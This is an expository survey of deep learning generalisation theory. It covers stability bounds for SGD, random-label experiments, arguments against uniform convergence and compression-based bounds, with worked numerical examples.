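Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses that the equation is exact and holds for any learning algorithm. For example, it holds for a lookup table that returns the stored label for any photograph it contains and otherwise guesses at random between two equally common animals. The table is never wrong on z′ if z′ was in the training set and is wrong half the time if it was not, so the gap is 50 percentage points. By itself, the equation only restates the gap, and an explanation also has to show why a particular training procedure reacts so little to a swap.

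### How far a prediction depends on the luck of the sample

The same property limits how much a prediction varies from one training set to another. Let F(S) be any number that depends on the training set, such as the probability that the trained network gives to "dog" for one fixed photograph. The Efron-Stein inequality, which Bousquet and Elisseeff quote in a version from 1986, is

variance of F ≤ ½ × the sum, over all n examples, of the average squared change in F when that example is swapped

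The inequality is exact when F is the average of n independent measurements, each with variance v. Swapping one measurement for a new one changes F by their difference divided by n, so the average squared change is 2v/n². Half the sum of n such terms is v/n, which is the variance of F.

If no swap moves the prediction by more than b, each squared change is at most b², and

variance of F ≤ n × b² / 2

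With n = 10,000 and b = 0.001, the variance is at most 10,000 × 0.000001 / 2 = 0.005, and the standard deviation is at most about 0.07. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least three quarters of all possible training sets would give a probability of "dog" within 0.14 of the average over training sets.

The engineer can now rule out that her network's answer depends largely on which 10,000 photographs she happened to collect. She still doesn't know whether the average answer is right. If every collection of daylight photographs leads to the same mistake about huskies, the variance is close to zero and the network is still wrong. The calculation also leaves out the random starting weights, which would add another term, and it doesn't cover photographs from a different source.

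The result is sensitive to b. If a swap can move the prediction by 0.01, the bound on the standard deviation is 0.71. That is useless for a probability, since a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. As the training set grows, the bound shrinks only if b falls faster than 1/√n.

The bound ε applies to the average gap over all training sets, but the engineer has only one. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (2026) recounts how researchers improved the guarantee for a single training set. For losses between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and the confidence level, the part of the bound due to stability was of order ε√n in 2002, √ε in 2018 and ε log n in 2020. With ε = 0.001 and n = 10,000, these come to 0.1, 0.03 and 0.009. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) adds that a term of order 1/√n, here 0.01, remains. Even if a network ignored its training data, its training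 error would vary by about that much from sample to sample.

### Stochastic gradient descent

To use these theorems, we need a value of ε for the way people actually train networks. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) derived one for stochastic gradient descent in *Train faster, generalize better*. They imagine two training runs with the same starting weights and the same random order of examples, on training sets that differ in one photograph, and track how far apart the two sets of weights drift.

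The simplest version draws one photograph per step. On most steps both runs draw the same one. Suppose that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, and that the learning rate is small enough. A step on the same photograph then never moves the runs further apart. With probability 1/n the runs draw the photograph that differs. Each run then moves by at most ηG, where η is the learning rate and G is the steepest slope the loss can have as the weights change, so the distance grows by at most 2ηG. Adding up the steps and multiplying by G, to turn a distance between weights into a difference in loss, gives

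ε ≤ (2G² / n) × the sum of the learning rates over all steps

With n = 10,000, G = 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.01, one pass through the photographs takes 10,000 steps, so the learning rates add up to 100 and the expected gap is at most 0.02. The bound rises to 0.1 after five passes and to 1 after fifty. A bound of 1 is uninformative because the loss lies between 0 and 1, so the gap could never be larger than that anyway.

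More data does not tighten the bound by itself. A pass over twice as many photographs takes twice as many steps, so at a fixed learning rate each pass still adds 0.02 to the bound. To tighten it, the engineer has to make fewer passes or lower the learning rate as her collection grows. In Zhao's example, the learning rate is proportional to 1/√n and the number of steps is proportional to n, so the bound shrinks like 1/√n.

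A penalty on large weights can help more. It makes the bowl curve upwards in every direction by at least some amount μ, so whenever the two runs train on the same example, their weights move closer together. The bound becomes 2G²/(μn), however long training lasts. But the penalty also pulls the weights towards zero regardless of the data, and if it is too strong, the network fits the data badly.

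Neural networks do not have convex losses. Two runs can sit on either side of a ridge, and a step on the same photograph can push them apart by a factor of up to 1 + ηK, where K measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Hardt and colleagues rescue part of the result by noting that the runs are identical until they reach the swapped photograph, which usually happens well into the first pass. If the learning rate has become small by then, the runs have less chance to separate. The theorem requires a learning rate of at most c/t at step t, for some constant c, and for losses between 0 and 1 it gives

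ε ≤ (1 + 1/(Kc)) / (n − 1) × (2cG²)^(1/(Kc+1)) × T^(Kc/(Kc+1))

where T is the number of steps. For fifty passes over 10,000 photographs, with c and G both equal to 1, the bound is 0.2 if K is 1. If K is 10, it is about 18, which is vacuous. With a constant learning rate, the same argument allows the distance between the runs to grow exponentially.

Real networks drift apart much more slowly than the theory allows. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks on data that differed in one example, using three image datasets and one text dataset, and recorded the distance between the weights every 100 updates. The distance grew less than in proportion to the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, and they call their bounds pessimistic. The distance also tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap. The weights diverged faster when the differing image came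 at the start of training, as the argument predicts.

They also found that halving the learning rate typically cut the gap by about half, most clearly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. This counts as a success under the interventionist test, because the convex bound is proportional to the learning rate. But a network trained with smaller steps for the same number of passes also fits its training data less closely, so a smaller gap need not mean fewer errors on new photographs.

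The argument for non-convex losses relies on drawing examples at random. Full gradient descent uses every photograph at every step, so the two runs differ from the first step. Hardt and colleagues could not prove that full gradient descent is stable in any reasonable sense on non-convex losses.

### Networks that fit their training data exactly

Many networks train long enough to fit every training label, and by then the bounds above are usually vacuous. The proofs also require the two runs to end with similar weights, which is more than stability needs, because networks with different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, if the engineer swaps two units in a layer, along with their connections, she changes many weights but none of the network's outputs.

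El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, avoid both problems by ignoring the path of training and studying an idealised end point. ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. They prove that the whole network is stable under four conditions:

- Some network of the same kind can fit the data with weight matrices no larger than a fixed size B, however many examples there are. The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
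- Among all networks that fit the training labels exactly, training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.
- The early layers contain a stable sub-network. It condenses each input to a single number, which with high probability changes by at most ε when one training example changes.
- The next layer's weight matrix is close to rank one, meaning that it passes on little except that single number.

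The last condition matters because doubling the input to ReLU layers doubles their output, so they can only multiply a single number by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative. The weights are too small to amplify the number much, so it must already be a reasonable size for each training example. A small change in it therefore causes only a limited change in the output.

El Harzli and colleagues also show that the rank condition cannot simply be dropped. Their counterexample is a three-layer network with two training examples, (½, 0) with label +1 and (0, ⅒) with label −1. Replacing the first input with (¼, 0) leaves the sub-network unchanged, but the full network's output for (½, 0) rises from 1 to 2. The example is extreme because the swap replaces half the training set. The predicted class also stays the same, since both outputs are positive.

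Researchers only partly know whether trained networks meet the conditions. The team trained networks with eight layers of 100 units on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with each dataset divided into two groups of five classes. When networks started from the same weights and trained on separate samples of 10,000 images, their sub-networks were about as stable as the full networks. The layers after the sub-networks came closer to rank one as the training set grew. These results support the third and fourth conditions for small networks, although the test changed the whole training set rather than one example.

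The theory behind the conditions is less complete. El Harzli and colleagues assume the stable sub-network exists and leave proving it as an open question, so their theorem moves the problem from the whole network to its early layers. Earlier theory guarantees a nearly rank-one layer, but only in very deep networks. Stable rank is a measure that equals 1 for an exactly rank-one matrix. If B is 2, bringing one layer's stable rank down to 1.01 takes a network about 70 times as deep as the one known to fit the data. The smallest-weights condition describes training that continues forever in infinitely small steps, and the team has not yet extended the result to ordinary stochastic gradient descent or tested larger designs.

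The theorem also multiplies the sub-network's ε by a large factor. For a network of L layers in which layer k is exactly rank one, the factor is 1 + 8B^(2L−k+1), which is 8,193 with eight layers, k = 7 and B = 2. If ε were 1/√n, the engineer would need about 67 million examples for the theorem to guarantee that the output changes by less than 1, when the correct outputs are −1 and 1.

### Computing the sensitivity instead of deriving it

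A formula has to allow for the worst training set anyone could collect. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) instead starts from the training set the engineer has and computes how much swapping examples in it could change the result.

Their method keeps an interval for every weight. At each training step, it computes the lowest and highest values the weight could have reached if up to k training examples had been replaced with anything. The final intervals contain every network that such replacements could produce. The method then passes a test example through the network using these intervals instead of single weights. A weight between 0.9 and 1.1 applied to an input of 2 gives a result between 1.8 and 2.2. The width of the resulting interval for the loss is a proven limit on how much the replacements can change the loss on that example. The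 loss doesn't have to be convex, but the intervals must stay finite.

That cap applies to one training set, whereas the expected gap is an average over all possible training sets. To connect the two, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also compute caps for larger numbers of swaps. By default, they multiply the cap for k additional swaps by e^(−k/√n), take the largest result, and multiply it by a correction factor of about 3.9 at 95 per cent confidence. With 500 examples, the cap for 22 additional swaps is still weighted by 0.37, so the final bound is small only if the cap stays small for dozens of swaps, not just one.

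| Data | Task | Network covered by the bound | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoons (artificial points in a plane) | Separate two crescents | Small network, 16 hidden units | 25 to 3,200 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Odd or even | Small network fed 50 summary numbers per image | 500 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Animal or vehicle | One to five small layers on top of a fixed image network, ResNet-18 | 500 |
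| Twitter posts | Hate speech or not | Small network on top of a fixed language model (Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B or Llama-3.2-1B) | 500 |

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker plot their bounds as curves and describe them as "orders of magnitude tighter" than other computable bounds that are certain to hold. Since those alternatives are often vacuous, the comparison alone does not show that the new bounds are close to the true gap. One rival method, which estimates its constants numerically, gave values below the true gap on the halfmoons data, so it was not a valid bound. The new bounds take between two and four seconds to compute for 500 examples and 100 training steps.

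The language models in the last row contain billions of weights, but the bound covers only the small network on top of them. The intervals widen with every layer and every training step, and can become so wide that the bound is vacuous.

A holdout bound is a strong alternative to this method as a certificate. Most of these experiments used 500 or 1,000 held-out examples to average the caps. With 1,000 such examples, a holdout bound would show with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate of the engineer's network is at most about 4 percentage points above the observed rate. The stability bound instead concerns the average result of training on other samples of the same size. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also sketch a bound for the gap of the one network she has, but describe it as considerably looser.

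They also warn that a design change that lowers the bound may have made the network less sensitive, or may only have made the intervals easier to compute. On ImageNet, for example, the bounds grew with the number of layers. They attribute this growth to the interval method, which means it isn't evidence against deeper networks.

### Limits that theorists acknowledge

Zhao concedes that uniform stability can be too strong a requirement for non-convex networks. It must hold for every training set, including one with shuffled labels, and a procedure that fits shuffled labels perfectly cannot have a small ε. He adds that stability bounds may fail to explain sharp differences in how well real networks generalise. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) calls classical stability often "non-diagnostic" for networks that fit their data exactly.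 According to the paper, the field lacks a theorem that determines when stability explains good generalisation and when it cannot.

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their results guarantee a small gap for a network that trains quickly, but don't show how to build one that trains quickly and also reaches a low training error.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) objects that nothing in the definition of stability "privileges any particular form of hypothesis". Of two procedures with the same ε, one could learn to classify animals by their shape and the other by the colour of the grass behind them. If the grass predicts the animal as well in new photographs from the same source as it did in training, both networks will have a small gap, and the stability theorem will hold for both.

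## The case that generalisation bounds do not explain deep networks

Critics argue that most published bounds do not even track a network's performance. Some depend on quantities that are the same whether or not a network has learned anything useful, and others get worse as performance improves.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran the original random-label experiment, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, on two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million larger ones in 1,000 classes. The researchers gave every training image a random label and trained standard networks on the result, without changing the architecture, learning rate or any other setting. Each image kept its random label throughout training, so a network could memorise the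 labels.

| Network and data | Real labels: training accuracy | Real labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
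| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks. On new images, the networks trained on random labels did no better than random guessing, which is right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 per cent on ImageNet. Yet they fitted all or nearly all of their training labels, and training took only a small factor longer than with the true labels.

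The team also replaced the CIFAR-10 images with random pixels. The convolutional networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and they began to converge sooner than with real images and random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images may be easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of object. When they randomised only some of the labels, the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching 90 per cent. The networks evidently learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the rest.

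The experiment rules out explanations based on a capacity measure C that depends only on the architecture and the training algorithm. For the small Inception network, C is the same whether the labels are real or random. With random labels the generalisation gap is 90 percentage points, so any valid bound calculated from C must be at least 90 points. The same bound applies with real labels, where the actual gap is only 14 points, and a better proof can't lower it below 90. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* states that a measure with the same value in both cases "could not possibly be a good measure of generalization".

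Even if gradient descent reaches only a small part of all the networks that an architecture allows, the networks it reaches are not simple in the classical sense. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* reconstructs the argument for this from the random-label experiment. If the reachable networks were simple, classical theory would predict a small gap between training and test error on any data. Test error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would have to be high too, but in the experiment it was close to zero.

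Zhang and colleagues applied the argument to the standard measures of the time, including the VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of networks is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. They proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10, with colour images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels and three values per pixel, that is 102,352 weights, and the networks in the experiment had more than a million. A class that can fit any labelling of the training set has a VC dimension at least as large as the training set, so the resulting bound is vacuous.

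Rademacher complexity measures how well the networks in a class can match coin flips:

R = average over random labels of the largest value of (1/n) × (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ))

Each σ is a random label of +1 or −1, and h(x) is the network's answer. The largest value comes from the network in the class that best matches those labels. If the best network typically matches 60 per cent of them, R is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it can match all of them, R is 1, the highest value possible, and the bound again allows any gap. CIFAR-10 has ten labels instead of two, but the same reasoning applies.

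The same 90-point gap quantifies Zhao's concession about uniform algorithmic stability. Because ε must also cover random labels, it is at least about 0.9. The argument does not apply to weaker kinds of stability, which take the data into account.

Classical theory also had a remedy for large models in regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random units during training. With both turned on, Inception V3 still fitted 91 per cent of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was AlexNet, which could not fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay. With every regulariser turned off, Inception V3's test accuracy on real ImageNet labels fell from 78 to 60 per cent, which is still far above chance.

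None of this applies to measures that depend on the particular network that training produced. For example, a network that memorises random labels might need larger weights than one that learns a real pattern, in which case a bound based on the size of the weights could distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues found an early reason to doubt this idea. They used a kernel method, which classifies an image by its similarity to each training image, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Preprocessing the images halved the test error, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, but raised the size of the solution from about 220 to 390.

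### Bounds that grow with more data

Theorists nevertheless spent the next few years deriving bounds from the weights of trained networks. Leaving out logarithms and terms for the size of the network and its inputs, several of these bounds have the form

gap ≤ (product of the layers' spectral norms × distance of the weights from their starting values) / (margin × √m)

The margin is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. The number of training examples, m, is in the denominator, so the bound seems certain to shrink as the training set grows.

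Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether generalisation bounds fall along with test error as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, updating the weights after every image. To make networks trained on different numbers of images comparable, they stopped training each one when it classified 99 per cent of its training images with a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training images. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m. These increases more than cancelled the √m in the bounds' denominators, and two leading bounds grew like m^0.68.

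With ten times as much data, the test error therefore fell by almost two thirds while the bounds grew nearly fivefold. Other settings gave milder results:

| Networks trained on MNIST | Test error with ten times the data | Bounds with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, one image per update | × 0.37 | × 4.8 |
| Five layers, 32 images per update | × 0.36 | × 0.59 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | × 0.45 | × 0.86 |

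The bounds thus moved in the right direction in some settings, though too slowly. But with the training set fixed at 16,384 images, using smaller batches slightly lowered the test error while raising the bounds by around two orders of magnitude.

Older bounds based only on the number of weights shrink like 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. They are vacuous, but in this respect they are better than the more refined bounds that replaced them. An engineer who used one of the newer bounds to decide whether to collect more photographs could conclude that more data would harm her network.

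### A case where uniform convergence has to fail

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence, the technique behind all these bounds, which requires training and test error to be close for every network in a class at once. Theorists usually tighten a loose bound by choosing a smaller class, so Nagarajan and Kolter considered the smallest class possible. It contains only the networks that the training algorithm produces from typical training sets, after a small share of unlucky ones has been discarded. They then constructed a problem in which uniform convergence fails even for this class.

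Each input in their problem has a label y, either +1 or −1, and consists of a few signal coordinates and a very large number D of noise coordinates. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed list of numbers with squared length 1/m. The noise is random, has nothing to do with the label, and has an average squared length of 32. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and adds y times the input for each of the m training examples. It ends up with

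signal weights = 2mu
noise weights = the sum of y × noise over the training examples

The classifier multiplies each weight by the matching coordinate and adds up the results. If the total has the same sign as y, the answer is correct. The signal always contributes 2mu · 2yu = 4y, because the squared length of u is 1/m. The contribution of the noise depends on the input:

- A new input has fresh noise, unrelated to the noise stored in the weights. With m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, it typically contributes about 1 in either direction. That is rarely enough to outweigh the 4 from the signal, and the classifier is wrong on roughly one new input in 25,000.
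- The weights contain a copy of each training example's own noise, which contributes about 32y. The total is about 36y, so the classifier gets every training example right.
- Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the signal and the label alone. The noise contributes about −32y, the total is −28y, and the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

Noise and reversed noise are equally likely, so the altered training set was as likely to occur as the original. The theorist can discard only one fixed collection of unlucky training sets. If she discards at most a quarter of them by probability, then with probability at least one half a random training set and its altered partner both remain. The guarantee must then cover the error, on the altered set, of the classifier trained on the original. That error is 100 per cent, while the classifier's error on new inputs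 is close to zero. The bound must therefore allow a difference of nearly 100 points, even though the classifier's error on its own training set is almost the same as its error on new inputs.

In general, the theorem shows that for any small ε, with enough noise coordinates, the generalisation gap is at most ε but the tightest possible uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. Choosing a smaller class would not help, because the result still holds when every classifier in the class has a test error below ε.

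Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same effect in an ordinary neural network. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to classify points in 1,000 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. As the number of training points, m, increased from 4,096 to 65,536, the test error fell roughly like 1/√m. They then moved every training point straight in or out to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new points have the same distribution as the old ones, so the altered training set is again as typical as the original, but the network's accuracy on it was 0 per cent.

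Plots of the network's decisions show how this can happen. Around each training point, the boundary between the classes bulges far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. Near random new points, it mostly runs between the spheres, as it should. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks generalise because they learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, and that uniform convergence fails because this boundary has many tiny irregularities around the training data.

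For deep networks this remains a conjecture. The proofs cover the linear classifier and an infinitely wide network with an unusual activation function, and the result for the spheres depends on measurements of a trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter add that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. In his later thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan conceded that the bounds may give "partial intuition" about the puzzle without fully explaining it.

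The proofs also apply only to bounds that limit the gap between training and test error in both directions. In the construction, the classifier does badly on an altered training set but well on new data, which is not a problem in practice. A bound that only limited how far test error could exceed training error would not have to cover this case. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques in effect bound both directions. They extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds, which grow as the trained weights move away from a prior that the theorist fixed before seeing the data.

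### Defences of uniform convergence

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) examined this gap in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. They studied linear regression with noisy labels and a huge number of irrelevant inputs. In this setting, the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data exactly is known to predict almost as well as possible. They first confirmed that a two-sided bound covering all linear models with weights no larger than this solution's grows without limit as the data increase, and that no other choice of class gives a two-sided bound tight enough to explain why the solution predicts so well.

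They then restricted the guarantee to solutions with zero training error. This removes the obstacle, because a solution trained on the original data set has a large error on the altered set, so the guarantee for the altered set no longer has to cover it. The restricted guarantee is tight enough to prove that the smallest solution predicts well. In this problem, neither small weights nor an exact fit is enough to guarantee good predictions, but the two together are. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to other classes of solutions for data with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. They concluded that bounds based on the size of the weights can explain why an exact fit to noisy data does no harm, "at least in some settings".

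Zhou and colleagues also noted that a one-sided bound always exists when a method works, since the theorist can take the class of all solutions with low test error. Such a bound explains nothing, because she has to know that the method works before she can define the class. A useful bound has to start from some other property, such as small weights.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, left the requirement alone and applied it to a different predictor. They split the gap with the help of a stand-in for the trained network:

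network's gap = (network's test error − stand-in's test error) + stand-in's gap + (stand-in's training error − network's training error)

If the stand-in behaves much like the network but belongs to a better-behaved class, uniform convergence can handle the middle term and other arguments the rest.

One of their examples uses strings of bits, say, 40 bits long, where flipping every bit of a string also flips its label. A classifier labels every string correctly except the exact opposites of its training strings. With 1,000 training strings, it is wrong on at most 1,000 of about a trillion possible strings. Uniform convergence still fails, because a training set made of those opposites would have been equally likely, and the classifier gets all of it wrong. The stand-in discards the first 20 bits of every training string and redraws them at random each time it classifies a string. It is therefore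 no longer reliably wrong on the opposites of the training strings, and by their formula the original classifier's expected gap is at most about 0.7 per cent.

These papers refute the blanket claim that uniform convergence can't explain models that fit their training data exactly. But they deal with linear regression and artificial problems, and each proof relies on detailed knowledge of how the problem was built. To apply the same approach to a network trained on photographs, someone would first have to work out which of the network's details to leave out of a stand-in.

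### Whether the measures track performance

Jiang and colleagues in 2019 and Dziugaite and colleagues in 2020 ran large-scale comparisons of many proposed measures of generalisation. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, point out that these comparisons often checked only whether a measure rose when a change of setting raised the test error. No measure passed this test under every change.

Zhang and Louis then ran a more demanding test, in which they made small changes to training that hardly affected test error and recorded how much the measures changed. Their main example is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from a network's input to its output. Researchers often regard it as the best of the measures based on weight size. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 to 50,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. They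 varied the learning rate and switched the optimiser between stochastic gradient descent with momentum and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm on small training sets | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | about 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | about 0.1 | moves up and down |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls about 10,000-fold |

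The path norm changed by a factor of about a million between runs whose test errors were similar. It also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training label. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, it climbed from about 0.01 to 1 during training and was still rising after that point, while with gradient descent it slowly fell. In another test, the researchers randomised a growing share of the labels and found that a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed whether the path norm rose or fell in response.

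Other measures failed less obviously. One well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was much less sensitive to the optimiser, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error differs widely between these datasets and falls at different rates as the training set grows. The measure therefore does little to explain why handwritten digits are easier to learn than colour photographs.

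Zhang and Louis also examined the tightest bounds available, which first compress the trained network into a shorter description. Much of the value of these bounds came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and grew as the training set grew, while the part that measures complexity hardly changed. They think such a bound may partly measure the quality of the compression instead of explaining why the original network works.

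In addition to their measurements, Zhang and Louis prove a result about the many networks whose normalisation steps cancel any overall change in the size of the weights. Training such a network with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay can be matched by a run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay varies over time. The two networks compute the same function at every step, but the weights in one become far larger. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights can therefore grow by orders of magnitude while the test error stays the same.

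Defenders of the measures can reply that the choice of optimiser affects which network training finds, so a good measure ought to respond to it. Zhang and Louis agree, but only where the network's predictions change too. Researchers have also developed versions that correct for the scale of the weights, but Zhang and Louis say that they tested such versions and still found reversals. Most of the examples in their main text, however, come from one network design on small image collections, so these examples do not establish how the measures behave on large language models.

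Stability under small changes is not enough either. Measures that only count a network's weights scored almost perfectly on stability, because training doesn't change the number of weights.

Zhang and Louis prefer a measure from earlier work by Valle-Pérez and Louis, based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. On two-class versions of the three image collections, the resulting bound was close to the test error, ranked the collections correctly and fell at about the right rates as the data grew. It therefore succeeds on the interventionist test for changes to the data. It cannot predict the effects of changes to the training method, since it ignores the optimiser, and the approximation used to calculate it leaves out how real networks develop new features during training.

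### Chan's verdict and the objections to it

Lawrence Chan, who entered the field as an undergraduate in early 2016, remembers cautious optimism that theorists would soon find the sense in which real networks are simple. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (April 2026), he argues that the random-label experiment ended that hope. He concedes that "killed" is a slight exaggeration, and he uses "deep learning theory" to mean the attempt to extend classical statistical learning theory to networks trained by stochastic gradient descent and derive bounds that explain their behaviour. In a follow-up the next day, he treated Nagarajan and Kolter's paper as the final blow. He wrote that a successful theory would have to give up worst-case guarantees over a whole class of networks, and that nobody had yet produced such a theory.

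According to the discussion under Chan's first post, the older theories would have been vindicated if networks had needed 100 times as many steps to fit random labels as to fit the true ones, or had failed to fit random labels at all. By Chan's account, they needed only 1.5 to 3.5 times as many.

One reader objected that the standard textbook of 2014, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, already contained methods that the experiment leaves untouched. In nonuniform learning, the theorist divides a huge class of models into a series of smaller classes and assigns each a weight in advance. The bound then takes the form

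test error ≤ training error + a penalty for the sub-class that contains the trained model

A network trained on real labels might belong to a simple sub-class with a small penalty, while one trained on random labels might belong to a complicated sub-class with a large penalty. On this view, Zhang and colleagues showed only that theorists needed a better measure of simplicity.

The objection is logically correct. The random-label argument excludes measures that ignore the data, but this penalty depends on the trained model. Wilson's defence of compression bounds also relies on letting the measure depend on the trained model. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their result also covers two-sided bounds that take a different value for each network. But they prove this for specially constructed problems, so it does not rule out a tight bound of this kind for a particular network trained on real data.

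Another reader compared the theory of deep learning to physics before the Second World War. Physicists then had idealised models, a good account of the hydrogen atom and several limiting cases. None of these fully explained the sun, but abandoning theory would have been a mistake. The reader added that newer theories of very wide networks use notions of generalisation unrelated to VC dimension, and that some of these theories reproduce networks' performance on MNIST.

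Chan answered that he wants more research on theory, and a few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he wrote more warmly about the work on very wide and very deep networks. But he thinks that anyone proposing a new theory should be able to name the insight that sets it apart from the bounds that failed. His example is Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the sun was about 20 million years old when biologists already had evidence for hundreds of millions. Kelvin did not know about radioactivity or the equivalence of mass and energy, and Chan thinks that no further work on the physics Kelvin had could have corrected the figure.

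## The case that compression bounds do explain them

Chan asked anyone proposing a new theory to name the insight that the failed bounds had missed. Wilson had already answered in 2025 with an old insight, that a network's performance on new data depends on the length of the trained network's shortest description. Even a huge architecture can produce networks with short descriptions.

He applies this to three findings that people often treat as peculiar to deep learning. The first is benign overfitting, in which networks that can fit pure noise still do well on real data. The second is that networks with more weights than training examples often do well too. The third is double descent, in which test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. Wilson argues that simple linear models behave in the same ways and that theorems known for decades allow for this behavior.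 He does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. He still finds some of its features distinctive, including that networks learn for themselves which inputs to treat as similar and that one architecture can learn from many kinds of data.

### A separate charge for each network

The simplest theorem behind his argument is the countable hypothesis bound, which belongs to the nonuniform learning that one of Chan's readers had in mind. Before seeing any data, the theorist divides a total probability of 1 among all the networks that training might return, and gives network h the share P(h). She can list them all, because a computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits. For errors between 0 and 1 and n independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every network at once:

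true error of h ≤ training error of h + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The proof starts with a single network that someone chose before collecting the data. The network's training error is an average of n independent results, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how much such an average is likely to differ from its expected value, which here is the true error. The probability that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With 10,000 photographs and t = 0.02, this limit is about 1 in 3,000.

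This step does not cover a trained network, because training picked that network for its low training error. The theorist therefore has to allow for every network that training could have picked. She gives each one its own margin t(h), and sets the margin so that the network's chance of exceeding it is at most P(h)δ:

e^(−2n t(h)²) = P(h)δ

Solving for t(h) gives the square root in the theorem. The probability that any network exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is δ because the P(h) sum to 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every network stays within its margin, including the one that training returns.

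The shares don't have to be correct, but the theorist must fix them before seeing the training data. If she gives large shares to networks that training never produces, the theorem still holds but the bound is loose.

### From probabilities to file sizes

A natural way to fix the shares is to choose a file format. If a network's file is L bits long, the theorist sets P(h) = 2^(−L). These shares add up to at most 1 as long as no valid file is the beginning of another. The files 0, 10 and 11, for instance, get shares of ½, ¼ and ¼. An ordinary file can meet the condition if it starts by announcing its own length, which costs about 46 extra bits for a file of one megabyte. Since ln(1/P(h)) is now L × ln 2, the bound becomes

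true error ≤ training error + √( (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The smallest possible L is the network's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute that length in general, but the size of any file that encodes the network is an upper limit, which is enough for the formula. In practice, one trains a network by any method, measures its training error, compresses it, and puts the training error and the compressed file size into the formula.

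A one-megabyte file has 8 million bits, and 8 million × ln 2 is about 5.5 million. With 10 million independent examples, the gap is at most √(5.5/20), or about 0.53. With a billion examples, it is at most about 0.05. The calculation doesn't use the number of weights. To guarantee a gap below 0.1, the engineer with 10,000 photographs would have to compress her network to about 290 bits, or 36 bytes.

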